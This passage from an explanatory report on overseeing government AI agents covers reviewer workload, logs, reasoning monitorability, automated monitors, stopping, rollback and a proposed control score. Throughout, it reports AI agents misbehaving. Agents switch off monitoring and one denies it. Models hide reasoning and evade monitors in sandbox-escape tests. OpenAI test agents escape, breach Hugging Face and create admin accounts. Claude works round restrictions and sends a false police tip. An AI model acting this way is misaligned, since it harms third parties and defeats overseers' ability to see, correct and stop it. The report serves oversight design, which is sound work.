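Better reviewing helps more than a better filter, because reviewers currently miss a larger share of harmful actions than the filter does. But reducing the number of harmful actions that agents attempt helps most. Even with perfect reviewers, the present filter would let through 2.4 harmful actions an hour, and halving the number attempted would achieve almost the same result with the present reviewers. Narrowing agents' permissions is therefore usually the first thing to try, since it can prevent some harmful actions without requiring more of anyone's attention.

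The calculation leaves out the filter's rate of false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags 5% of harmless actions, one reviewer receives 69 requests an hour and has 52 seconds for each. At 20%, the same person receives 247 and has less than 15 seconds for each. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people given a short description decided in about 16 seconds and caught 45% of unsafe requests. Those who saw the consequences took about twice as long and caught 76%. The display accounts for some of that difference, but if the department's reviewers caught only 45%, they would miss 7.7 harmful actions an hour.

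Reviewing every request would not be a good alternative, even if the department could afford it. If seven reviewers caught the same 70% of the harmful actions they saw, they would stop 8.4 an hour, only 1.7 more than with the filter. They would probably catch less than 70%, since 99 of every 100 requests would be harmless.

A supplier's accuracy figure does not show how much human review a system will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. For each to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A department should therefore ask suppliers how much review a system needs to reach the required reliability.

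### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Reducing the number of approval points saves time, but there is little evidence that it makes people more careful at those that remain. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and asked the participant about the other ten, including all seven that went too far. Participants blocked 54% of those seven, slightly less than participants who were asked about all 18 actions. The experiment isn't a fair test of fatigue, because the whole day's decisions took about two minutes. Someone who has already answered 300 prompts might well benefit from fewer.

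The timing of approval points also matters. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people monitor agents and repair their mistakes. Checks at calculated points during the task reduced the total time by 13.54% compared with one check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. An early check stops an error before later steps build on it. The experiment measured time, not harm, but the same reasoning supports asking a rent agent to confirm who lives in a home before it searches for the residents' income.

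Reviewers also need better evidence at each approval point, and the results from Hossain and colleagues make this the best-supported improvement. *Are You Sure?* (2026), which tested how easily a compromised agent could deceive 303 people, similarly recommends making verification easy and using warnings that interrupt the user. However, Hossain and colleagues cite *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) for an interface that helped people find errors faster but also increased their false confidence.

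Planted errors are a promising way to keep reviewers alert, although nobody seems to have published a test of them on people supervising agents. Airports already insert images of imaginary weapons into X-ray scans of luggage, because people overlook rare things. In a 2005 laboratory experiment on simulated luggage, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Planted errors also show a department what share of harmful actions its reviewers catch, which may be their greater advantage. They must be as hard to spot as real errors, and the system must never carry them out, even if a reviewer approves them.

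Reviewers could also record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Both aircraft experiments used this order, but neither had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show that the order helped. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that designs which make people think before accepting AI advice reduced overreliance, though participants liked these designs least. The method suits a single question, such as who seems to be in a house in drone footage, but not a forty-step investigation, which the analyst would have to repeat.

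The evidence on training is mixed. West Point cadets, who learn about AI and about decisions with serious consequences, resisted bad advice better than the public did. But they were also better at the task, with 77% right in practice against 52%. The difference in resisting bad advice remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this, but they accept that they cannot prove training caused it, and they had surveyed the public three years earlier. Green cites older research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. A short general course on AI might even be counterproductive if it moved staff from knowing nothing to knowing a little, because people who knew a little deferred most in the nine-country experiment. Practice at spotting errors in the actual work, with feedback, seems more likely to help.

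Rotating reviewers has the least evidence behind it. It is a reasonable precaution because people lose attention during long monitoring, but if reviewers change every hour, each may know less about the case. Rotation would probably work better for alerts that a person can judge separately than for an investigation that lasts all day.

### Setting limits beforehand

Better review does not help much when no single decision is worth stopping for. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies and declines unimportant requests, processing dozens of items an hour. She would lose most of the benefit of delegating if she approved every item, but if she looked only at overall patterns, she might learn too late that the agent had been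 careless with unpublished work.

Baum and colleagues conclude that some oversight must happen before the agent starts. The person in charge writes a "normative agenda", which contains rules, constraints, values and the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. The agent works within this agenda, and afterwards the person inspects the logs and the agent's justifications and revises the agenda for the next round. Baum and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight and intend it to supplement intervention during the work.

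On their account, the agenda must include the purposes of the office, because an agent can handle each message competently while working against them. Similarly, an automated car can respond correctly to every pedestrian and junction and still fail an owner who cares more about arriving safely than quickly. Unlike human staff, an agent does not pick up such purposes from colleagues, so someone has to write them down in a form that the agent can follow and a person can later check.

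Simple versions of this already exist, such as advance permission for a cyber defence agent to isolate office laptops. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that the developers set controls and planned with agents beforehand, as well as monitoring them and reviewing the results. Luo and Leon-Garcia have built a prototype in which a written specification defines what a group of agents may do and separate software enforces it.

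The main difficulty is that the situations that matter most are often those nobody foresaw. Suppose a health ministry's agent has instructions to decline meetings with people who have no official role. A laboratory technician asks for ten minutes with the minister about a contaminated batch of vaccine, and the agent declines, as instructed. A rule about safety warnings would have helped, but only if someone had thought of it beforehand. A general instruction to ask about anything important would leave the model to judge what is important, as in targeting.

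Yan's experiment suggests that people are also reluctant to decide in advance what an agent may do. One group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action. Overall, their rate of blocking excessive actions was about 20 percentage points lower.

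This was a hard test for the idea because the categories were so broad that a rule against spending would have blocked a taxi the user needed. Some members of this group also joined later, without random assignment. A department with lawyers and several weeks to write rules should produce better ones. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who have written rules will review the remaining cases more carefully.

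Rules also depend on software to identify what they cover. Yan tested a model that sorted tools into categories by their descriptions, and found that a "never" rule would have missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Referring doubtful cases to a person reduced this only to 11%, because the model was often confident when it was wrong.

Limits on what an agent can do partly address the problem of foresight, because they work even in situations nobody has imagined. An agent without permission to delete records cannot delete them, whatever the reason. The problem is also easy to exaggerate, since people do predict some of the worst failures. Before Robodebt began, departmental lawyers warned that its averaging would be unlawful. But such limits would not have helped the technician, whose warning went unread. To catch that kind of failure, the ministry would have to read a sample of the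 messages its agent declined, and a sample can miss rare cases.

How far the law accepts anticipatory oversight is unsettled. Baum and colleagues argue that it is compatible with Article 14 of the EU AI Act, while Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, consider the Act's oversight rules ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. Both could be right, because Article 14 can allow an agenda without requiring one. The EU has since approved postponing the duties for high-risk systems, which leaves time for guidance on this question.

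Revising the agenda after each round works well for mistakes that are frequent and repairable. If the ministry's agent wrongly turns away 20 journalists, an official can apologise and change the rule. But if an agent's mistaken analysis puts a family's house on a list of targets, revising the agenda afterwards can protect only other families. Such a case still needs a person with time, independent evidence and the freedom to refuse, however carefully a command has written its limits.

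## What an overseer can see: logs, reasoning and automated monitors

An official who does not want to rely on an agent's own summary can check the log of its actions, the text the model wrote while working (its visible reasoning), or alerts from software that watches the agent. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell from such evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. An agent's accuracy does not determine how easy it is to monitor.

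### Logs

A log lists each search an agent ran, each record it changed and each message it sent, usually with the time and result. It can include details that the agent's summary omits. For example, if an invoice agent reports that it found no amendment to a contract, the log shows whether it searched both registers or only one. If it searched only one, the log does not show why.

Most logs are too long to read. If the housing agency's rent agent checks 2,000 tenants a week and takes a hundred steps for each, it makes 200,000 log entries. At ten seconds an entry, reading one week's log would take about 556 hours, and the mistaken note about the tenant's son would look like all the other notes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that much of the material is repetitive. This is partly because the model rereads everything so far before each new step. If every step adds one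 page, the full inputs over a hundred steps come to 5,050 pages (1 + 2 + … + 100), of which only 100 are new. Software can store just the new pages, but a department should be slow to discard them, because the same agent can act differently on the same instruction another day, so running it again may not show what happened.

Logs can also be incomplete, because a tool may run on another company's computers. Suppose a grants agent asks an outside service to check an applicant's company. The department's log contains the question and the answer, "no concerns", but not which databases the service searched, or that it passed the applicant's name to a third firm. The six agencies warn that a compromised agent could use such a tool to move data out unnoticed. The Digital Transformation Agency tells Australian agencies to monitor outside agents and tools as well as their own. In practice, this means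 the contract must give them a right to the supplier's logs. When several agents share a job, each may keep its own log, and some agents may start others that the operators never see. The cyber agencies therefore want one audit log of everything that passes between agents.

Even a complete log shows only which account took an action, not whoever was directing it, which is why the procurement agent's log looked normal during the fraud. If an attacker steals one of the secret keys that agents use to identify themselves to other software, the log will likewise show only the agent's account. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving every agent its own keys and recording what information its tools retrieved. Separate keys limit what an attacker can do with a stolen one. The record is more useful against planted text, because an investigator can search it for the sentence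 that changed what the agent did.

All this assumes that the log is genuine. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, reported that agents had switched off safety monitoring during routine programming work and that one of them denied it. The reason was unknown at the time. A department can protect its logs by having the ordinary software that carries out tool calls write each entry and send it to a machine where the agent has no account. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, an essay for METR, argues that whatever records or displays an agent's activity is security-critical, and that overseers should treat everything the agent writes as untrusted. Officials read logs through other software, so an accurate log does not help them if the agent's text can change what appears on the screen.

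Rein also observes that agents in recent incidents left a lot of evidence, so current models still seem fairly bad at hiding their actions. This is only partly reassuring, because nobody would have recorded an incident that left no evidence.

### Visible reasoning

A log entry might show that the rent agent searched for the son's income. A reviewer needs to know why, and the agent's reasoning might show that it had taken a letter addressed to him as proof of where he lived. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests that agencies record a model's reasoning to explain how agents reach decisions, if necessary by prompting the model to "think step-by-step".

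Not long ago, there was good support for relying on models' written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from rival AI companies, universities and government, called monitoring it a new but fragile opportunity. The paper argued in part that a model has to write out its intermediate steps on a hard task because it has nowhere else to keep them, so a long harmful plan would tend to appear in the text. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitoring the reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what their reasoning contained, and took this as good news.

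By December both kinds of reassurance had weakened. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the Institute's pre-release tests of models, and 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main figures. Researchers had models solve maths problems without writing out their working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. The Institute also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Newer models did this more often than older ones, but struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. The test covered only models that were explicitly told to do this, and the Institute gives no figure for how often anything similar happens in ordinary use.

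The 40-minute figure measures the difficulty of maths problems, and casework is different. But few judgements in a benefits file would take an official even six minutes. Deciding that a letter shows where someone lives takes seconds, so models could probably always do it without writing out their reasoning. Recorded reasoning was therefore never a dependable account of the small judgements that can determine an allowance or a target. It is better evidence of long plans, which models still cannot easily carry out without writing anything down.

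Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the Institute's findings, that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected. The Institute's *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, had predicted a decline as recently as May, based on interviews with 25 experts. Developers have found much the same in their own models. OpenAI's safety document for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, states that the model's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs.

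The causes lie mostly in how companies build models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines four influences on the same two properties: what a model can do without visible reasoning and how well it controls the reasoning it shows. The influences are pretraining (the first stage, when a model learns to predict text), architecture, reinforcement learning (when it learns from rewards) and training on data written by other models. Models that predicted text better after pretraining could do more without visible reasoning, and some changes of architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and model-written data could increase a model's control over the reasoning it shows.

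OpenAI calls these two properties imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. The result on pretraining is more troubling, because better prediction is the purpose of that stage. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link and asks all the leading companies to publish their figures. The result on control is less settled, because OpenAI had found in March that control fell as models received more training after pretraining. The two findings may hold for different kinds of training, but a department that relied on the March finding would have had about eight months before the later one appeared.

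Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's account of a small experiment, separate from its commercial models, in which the training acted on the reasoning text itself. The share of reward hacks (shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly) that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training had no access to the reasoning, that share stayed about the same. If a department had a supplier train an agent until its reasoning satisfied the auditors, the reasoning might look better but leave out more of the agent's mistakes.

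The damage may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. Monitoring improved in all three experimental models whose reasoning had become less useful. The method has not yet been shown to work on the much larger models that governments buy.

Models also respond to being watched. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It also reports that OpenAI's agents wrote markedly less reasoning when told that a monitor was present. Telling an agent that auditors will read its reasoning may therefore reduce how much it writes.

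Privacy also complicates the Australian advice. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests that explanations should not expose personal or sensitive data, and that agencies should use an auditable record of the decision where the reasoning might do so. In casework the reasoning is nearly always about somebody's private life, so agencies that followed this advice closely would often keep a tidy account and lose the working text, which is more valuable as evidence. It would be better to keep both, restrict access to the working text, and use it to guide investigations but never as the official reason for a decision. If the reasoning mentions the letter to the son, an investigator knows where to look, but the agent may have relied on the letter even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

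### Automated monitors

Because people cannot read all this material, other models increasingly review it first. AISI says it is typical for one frontier model to review another's actions and reasoning. The monitor often scores each run for how suspicious it looks, and software then blocks the worst cases, sends doubtful ones to a person and files the rest. This can be quick. In an OpenAI case that Rein cites, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

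False alarms largely determine whether such a monitor is practical, and published scores can hide them. *Monitoring monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's earlier finding, multiplies the share of bad runs a monitor catches by the share of harmless runs it leaves alone. A monitor that flags everything therefore scores zero, as it should, but two monitors with the same score can produce very different numbers of false alarms. Suppose ten of a department's 10,000 runs are harmful. One monitor catches 90% of harmful runs and leaves 90% of harmless ones alone, while another catches 82% and leaves 99% alone. Both score about 0.81, yet the first produces 999 false alarms and the second about 100. At ten minutes an alert, staff would need about 168 hours for the first monitor and 18 for the second, and the extra hours would catch roughly one more harmful run. That could be worthwhile for a targeting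 agent, but not for one that books meeting rooms.

Each false alarm that pauses an agent also delays somebody's claim and adds to reviewers' fatigue. Making the monitor less sensitive can reduce false alarms, but it will then miss more real problems. AISI revised its monitor for detecting cheating in tests several times to reduce false alarms, then checked how many examples found by hand the monitor missed. AISI still treats the monitor's counts as a minimum. Departments should likewise consider that a month without alerts may mean the monitor missed problems, just as it may mean the agents caused none.

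When the reasoning is missing or uninformative, a monitor has to rely on the model's actions. The Institute tested this by having models try to leave simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. 凤凰网 reports that in the least protected sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused to try. Mythos refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all its runs (0.45 × 0.36 ≈ 0.16). The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards switched off. The success rate excluding refusals was lower, at 32%, for the newest model tested, which the Institute calls DERWENT.

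The monitor caught almost every attempt that required the most complicated actions. This is another argument for least privilege, since narrow permissions may force a misbehaving agent to take complicated steps that a monitor is more likely to detect.

A second monitor helps only if it catches some harmful runs that the first misses. Two monitors that each miss 20% of harmful runs will together miss 4% if their mistakes are unrelated (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), but still 20% if they miss the same runs. Similar models have usually learned from similar text, so they may make the same mistake, such as accepting a letter as proof of residence. Planted instructions that work on the agent may also work on a monitor built on a similar model, since it reads the same text. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several independent monitors that check agents' reports against system logs.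 A department can test the monitors' independence by giving them the same planted cases and counting how many they all miss. Fixed rules, such as holding any payment to a bank account added that day, are crude but useful because the wording of an invoice can't change how they apply.

Some newer monitors examine a model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers, instead of what it writes. Researchers can translate parts of this activity into ordinary text, which could reveal information that the model may process internally but leave out of its written reasoning. These translations can be wrong, and there is no plain-language original to check them against. Anthropic said in December 2026 that such tools support its production monitors but cannot yet be a primary line of defence.

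### Who is allowed to look

Public bodies often lack the access that these methods require. Reading a model's internal activity requires access to the model itself, but a department that rents one over the internet receives only text, and may not receive all of it. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it showed customers a summary of the reasoning and withheld the original, partly for commercial reasons. A summary can omit the sentence an investigator needs, so before buying, a department should find out whether it will be able to keep the original reasoning or only a summary.

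Secrecy also limits what buyers can learn from public testing. According to 凤凰网, the Institute has not disclosed which company made DERWENT. This may be justified, since companies might not otherwise submit unreleased models for testing. But a department could read that DERWENT got past a monitor in a third of its attempts and not know that it was about to buy that model.

The supplier of an AI model may be unable to monitor it on a classified network. Its engineers understand the model but may not have clearance to read the logs, and monitors that run on the supplier's own computers cannot reach a network with no outside connection. The armed forces have cleared staff who can read the logs, but those staff may know little about the model. The supplier could install its monitors inside the network and have a few engineers cleared to maintain them. Otherwise, the people who investigate a strange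 result will lack either access to the logs or knowledge of the model.

Even within government, clearance alone is not enough, because officials may see secret material only if their work requires it. In the missile launcher example, an analyst with access only to the satellite and drone pictures could confirm that the launcher was there, but could not check why the agent looked there or whether it had understood the intercepted message correctly. Perhaps three people at headquarters are allowed to read the whole log, and every false alarm about that agent goes to one of them. Before a command connects such an agent to its sources, it should make sure that enough reviewers have access to all of those sources.

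## Correcting, stopping and undoing

Once someone notices an agent going wrong, they can correct it, stop it or undo what it has done. For the housing agency's rent agent, correcting means telling it that the tenant's son lives elsewhere and letting it continue. Stopping means it takes no further steps. Undoing means restoring the allowance, deleting the notes and informing everyone who relied on them.

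Correcting, stopping and undoing an agent's actions all depend on someone noticing the problem in time and having a working way to intervene. Correcting relies most on the agent, which has to apply the correction to everything that followed from the mistake. It might delete the note about the son but still count his income. Stopping relies on the agent much less if ordinary software can end its process, but if the only control is a message telling it to stop, the agent has to comply. People can undo many effects without the agent's help, though an agent that is still running may cut the allowance again the following week. Some effects cannot be undone, such as a tenant losing her home before the agency restores her payment.

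A correction or stop command may also reach only part of the work. If an orchestrator has already given three other agents their tasks, correcting the orchestrator leaves those agents working from the old instruction. If an agent has put 400 letters in a mailing queue, halting the agent does not prevent the mailing system from sending them later.

### Stopping halfway

Suppose an agent pays each of 9,000 tenants a £600 allowance on the last working day of the month, and updates the payment records after every 500 payments. An official sees a suspicious amount and halts the agent after 4,200 payments. The other 4,800 tenants now have no rent money. The records include only the first 4,000 payments, so if someone restarts the run from there, 200 people will receive the allowance twice, at a cost of £120,000.

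Stopping an agent partway through an update can leave a system worse off than if the update had never started. Suppose an update first changes how a database stores case numbers and then replaces the program that reads them. If someone halts the agent between those two steps, the old program cannot read the new format and nobody can open a case. Staff then have to finish the update or reverse the first step. If the agent chose the steps itself, they must first work out from the log how far it got.

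Database software has long used transactions, groups of changes that either all take effect or all fail, to avoid leaving work half done. But a transaction normally covers one database, and an agent's work may also involve a bank, a mailing company and another department. Giving each payment a unique reference number helps, because the bank can reject a second payment with the same number.

Designers can also provide two stop controls, one that lets the agent finish the current item and one that halts it immediately. Finishing the item is usually better if staff suspect an ordinary mistake, but an immediate halt is better if they suspect an attack, since every further step may help the attacker. In the payment run, the official might do best to hold only the suspicious payment and let the rest continue. A department should practise both stops on a copy of its system, because it is hard to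 predict what state an interrupted agent will leave behind.

### What rollback can restore

Rollback returns systems and records to the state they were in before the agent acted. Suppose an agent wrongly changes 300 addresses on Monday and the department finds out on Thursday. By then, staff have updated 2,000 other records. Restoring Monday's backup would correct the 300 addresses but lose the 2,000 updates. Reversing only the agent's changes would be better, but this requires a log of every old address. Even then, if staff have since edited 40 of the 300 records, someone has to check those individually.

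Meanwhile, letters have gone to the wrong addresses, and an overnight transfer has copied the errors to two other agencies. The department could have reversed nearly everything on Monday afternoon. How much of an action can be undone therefore depends partly on how soon someone notices it. A supplier that promises an "undo" function should state how long after an action it still works.

### OpenAI's late stop

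OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that models it was testing for hacking ability had left their closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. In a technical report the following month, it set out what its staff had known and when.

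| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some of this at about that time |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's internal network | After an alert, on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Put a shared internal service out of action | Staff took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
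| 7–8 July | Reached the internet by a new route | Staff had resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Gained control of parts of OpenAI's own systems | After a new alert, OpenAI stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

OpenAI therefore had an alert 23 days before it contained the agents. The decision on 27 June is understandable, since a hacking test is bound to produce suspicious activity. But the people on call lacked information that others in the company had. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen agents leaving one another messages a month earlier. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not yet understand the significance of those messages in early July. A warning is useful only if it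 reaches someone who can interpret it and has the authority to stop the work.

OpenAI also took some time to learn that it was the source of the intrusion. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had announced the intrusion without saying who was behind it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

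Staff let the test continue on 27 June, so the episode does not show whether the agents would have obeyed an order to stop. In early July, staff revoked credentials and closed the routes the agents had been using, but by 8 July agents had found another route. On 19 July, a different model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential.

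Training may have encouraged this. Axios reports that in one training run, agents increasingly learned to look for weaknesses in their surroundings when their intended tools failed, and sometimes earned rewards for it. An agent trained this way may treat a withdrawn permission like a broken tool and look for another way to finish the task. Anyone stopping an agent should therefore end its process as well as cut off its access.

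The final shutdown was also slow. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that every task using this family of models was shut down, but they found one more model and shut it down on 29 July. To stop all its agents, an organisation needs an accurate list of what is running. Responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and began rebuilding the affected systems from scratch. None of these steps could reverse the copying of four private code repositories from Hugging Face.

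OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This is probably the most useful change for other organisations to copy, because the person on call no longer has to be certain before stopping something. A benefits agency would need an exception for its monthly payments, because pausing them can do more harm than the suspected fault. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but the company improved its detection with the benefit of hindsight, and the alert in June did not lead anyone to stop the test.

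### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes less serious cases, some of them on US government websites. Claude models submitted sensitive forms, for example, and got round restrictions on data available only for a fee. According to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), most of the behaviour was what the company calls "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". In one case, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped beforehand.

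The best-known case happened on 18 July. Claude Haiku 4.5, a model that Anthropic sells, had the job of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the form for tips and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description.

Unlike most of the others, this case apparently involved no restriction for the model to get round. Anthropic had forbidden logins, purchases and destructive submissions, among other things. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its wording "did not rule out form submissions". A model could therefore have sent the tip while obeying every listed prohibition.

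The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on 7 October. By those dates, detection took 72 days and notification another nine. A stop button would not have helped, because the model needed only moments to send the form and nobody was watching. The evidence was in the log all along, but someone had to read the log, or software had to search it, before anyone could find out.

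The police website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so Anthropic could fairly say that the real-world impact was minimal. This outcome was partly luck. If a detective had spent a week on the tip, deleting it from police records would not have recovered that time.

Searching old logs can take even longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases of models gaining access to other organisations' systems. The scan missed a fourth case, from January, because it left out a set of transcripts that the company identified only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as severe. It is encouraging that a company can search on this scale, but it may find an incident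 too late to reverse the effects.

Anthropic has also tried to stop some actions without waiting for a person. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts someone. Ending the task matters because a persistent model might otherwise try another route. But the software checks for escapes and unexpected internet access, so it would probably not have flagged a form on a website the model was allowed to visit. After the tip, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

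Both companies' cases arose at laboratories, many of them in tests designed to push models hard. OpenAI found that when models ran with the instructions and software of its ordinary ChatGPT product, their tendency to break into infrastructure during the same test could fall more than a hundredfold. A government body, the UK's AI Security Institute, has had a similar experience in testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs there. The Institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. These figures do not measure how often an agent in a benefits office would do anything comparable. However, a department could easily be worse at noticing such actions than the laboratories, which built the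 models and employ specialists to study their transcripts.

The outsiders in these cases could not stop the agents at their source. Hugging Face could only defend its own systems, and the Philadelphia police did not know that an agent was involved. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that even regulators lack suitable tools to intervene in what agents do. A public body could at least require its agents to identify themselves on outside websites and give a contact who can halt them.

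### A score for control

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes measuring people's control over military agents while the agents work. Sahoo argues that control can weaken during a mission, though debates usually treat it as something a system either has or lacks. The proposal measures control for each of six failures on a scale from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control).

| Failure | What goes wrong | Measure | Alert below |
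|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent understands an order differently from the person who gave it | *n*₁ = 1 − average distance between intended and actual meaning | 0.7 |
| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but changes little | *n*₂ = (actual change ÷ intended change) ÷ target, capped at 1 | 0.6 |
| Belief resistance | The agent trusts its own evidence over the operator's judgment | *n*₃ = 1 − (largest gap in confidence ÷ maximum gap) | 0.6 |
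| Commitment irreversibility | Small actions add up to something nobody can undo | *n*₄ = 1 − (irreversibility used ÷ budget) | 0.3 |
| State divergence | The operator's picture of the agent is out of date | *n*₅ = 1 − (time since last check-in ÷ maximum time) | 0.5 |
| Cascade severance | Agents react defensively to one another and the operator loses the group | *n*₆ = share of agents that respond and follow orders | 0.7 |

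The overall control score is the lowest of the six, min(*n*₁, …, *n*₆). An average could hide a serious failure, since five measures at 1 and one at 0.1 would average 0.85. Above 0.8, the agents work normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the commander checks on them more often. Below 0.6 they may take only reversible actions, below 0.4 every action needs explicit permission, and below 0.2 they enter a safe state, such as returning to base. Software outside the agents enforces these limits, so the agents' own reasoning cannot override them.

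Sahoo illustrates the score with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. The score starts at 0.92. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds in false sensor data that suggests a valuable target. Three drones accept the data as real, and the score falls to 0.64. The commander tells the drones to ignore the target. Two of the three comply. The third acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. At minute 28 the score is 0.58, so the software limits all eight drones to reversible actions. The commander then resets the third drone's beliefs about the target and has it rebuild them from trusted sources. The score rises to 0.71, then to 0.86 by minute 45.

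Sahoo chose these numbers to show how the parts fit together, not from measurements, and acknowledges that the measures still need calibrating against real agents. The formulas can still be tested on the scenario's own figures.

The third drone carried out 40% of the correction, against a target of 60%, so its correction measure is 0.67 (0.4 ÷ 0.6), above the alert line of 0.6. The measure is designed to detect ignored corrections, but it would raise no alert about this drone, which ignored most of one. It would raise an alert only if the drone carried out less than 36% (0.6 × 0.6) of the correction. Sahoo's text describes both the correction and belief measures as below their alert lines, but only the belief measure was, at 0.58, and it alone caused the restriction.

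The belief measure compares the agent's stated confidence with the operator's. If the drone had behaved the same way but reported less confidence in the false target, the belief measure might have been 0.75. That would have made the overall score 0.67 and left the drones free to take irreversible actions. An agent that concealed its disagreement would therefore keep more freedom than one that reported it. Setting the target at 100% would largely solve this, because the correction measure would then be 0.40, low enough to cause the restriction by itself.

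The recovery is also inconsistent with the formula. At minute 33, 0.71 of the irreversibility budget remains, and that measure sets the overall control score. The formula adds up irreversible actions and never subtracts any, so the score cannot reach 0.86 unless the commander grants a larger budget, which the scenario does not mention. A larger budget would raise the score without making the drones' earlier actions any easier to reverse.

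A more serious weakness is that the budget does not require anyone to approve an irreversible action before an agent takes it. Each action receives a score from 0 for fully reversible to 1 for fully irreversible, and Sahoo's example of a 1 is sending an authorisation to release a weapon. Each drone has a budget of 5 and must pause once its total reaches 5. If an agent with this budget sent one such authorisation, the irreversibility measure would fall to 0.8, and the commander would only check on it more often. The overall score would limit the agent to reversible actions after the third authorisation, and the budget rule by itself would make it pause only after the fifth. A smaller budget would not prevent the first authorisation, because the agent pauses after the action that exhausts the budget. Sahoo also wants agents to show commanders their planned actions, so an attentive commander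 could intervene.

The budget works better for the problem it was designed for, small actions that add up. If an agent sends 100 messages that each score 0.05, it must pause by the hundredth, although no single message would have seemed worth stopping for. A command could keep the budget for small actions and require approval for any action that scores above, say, 0.5.

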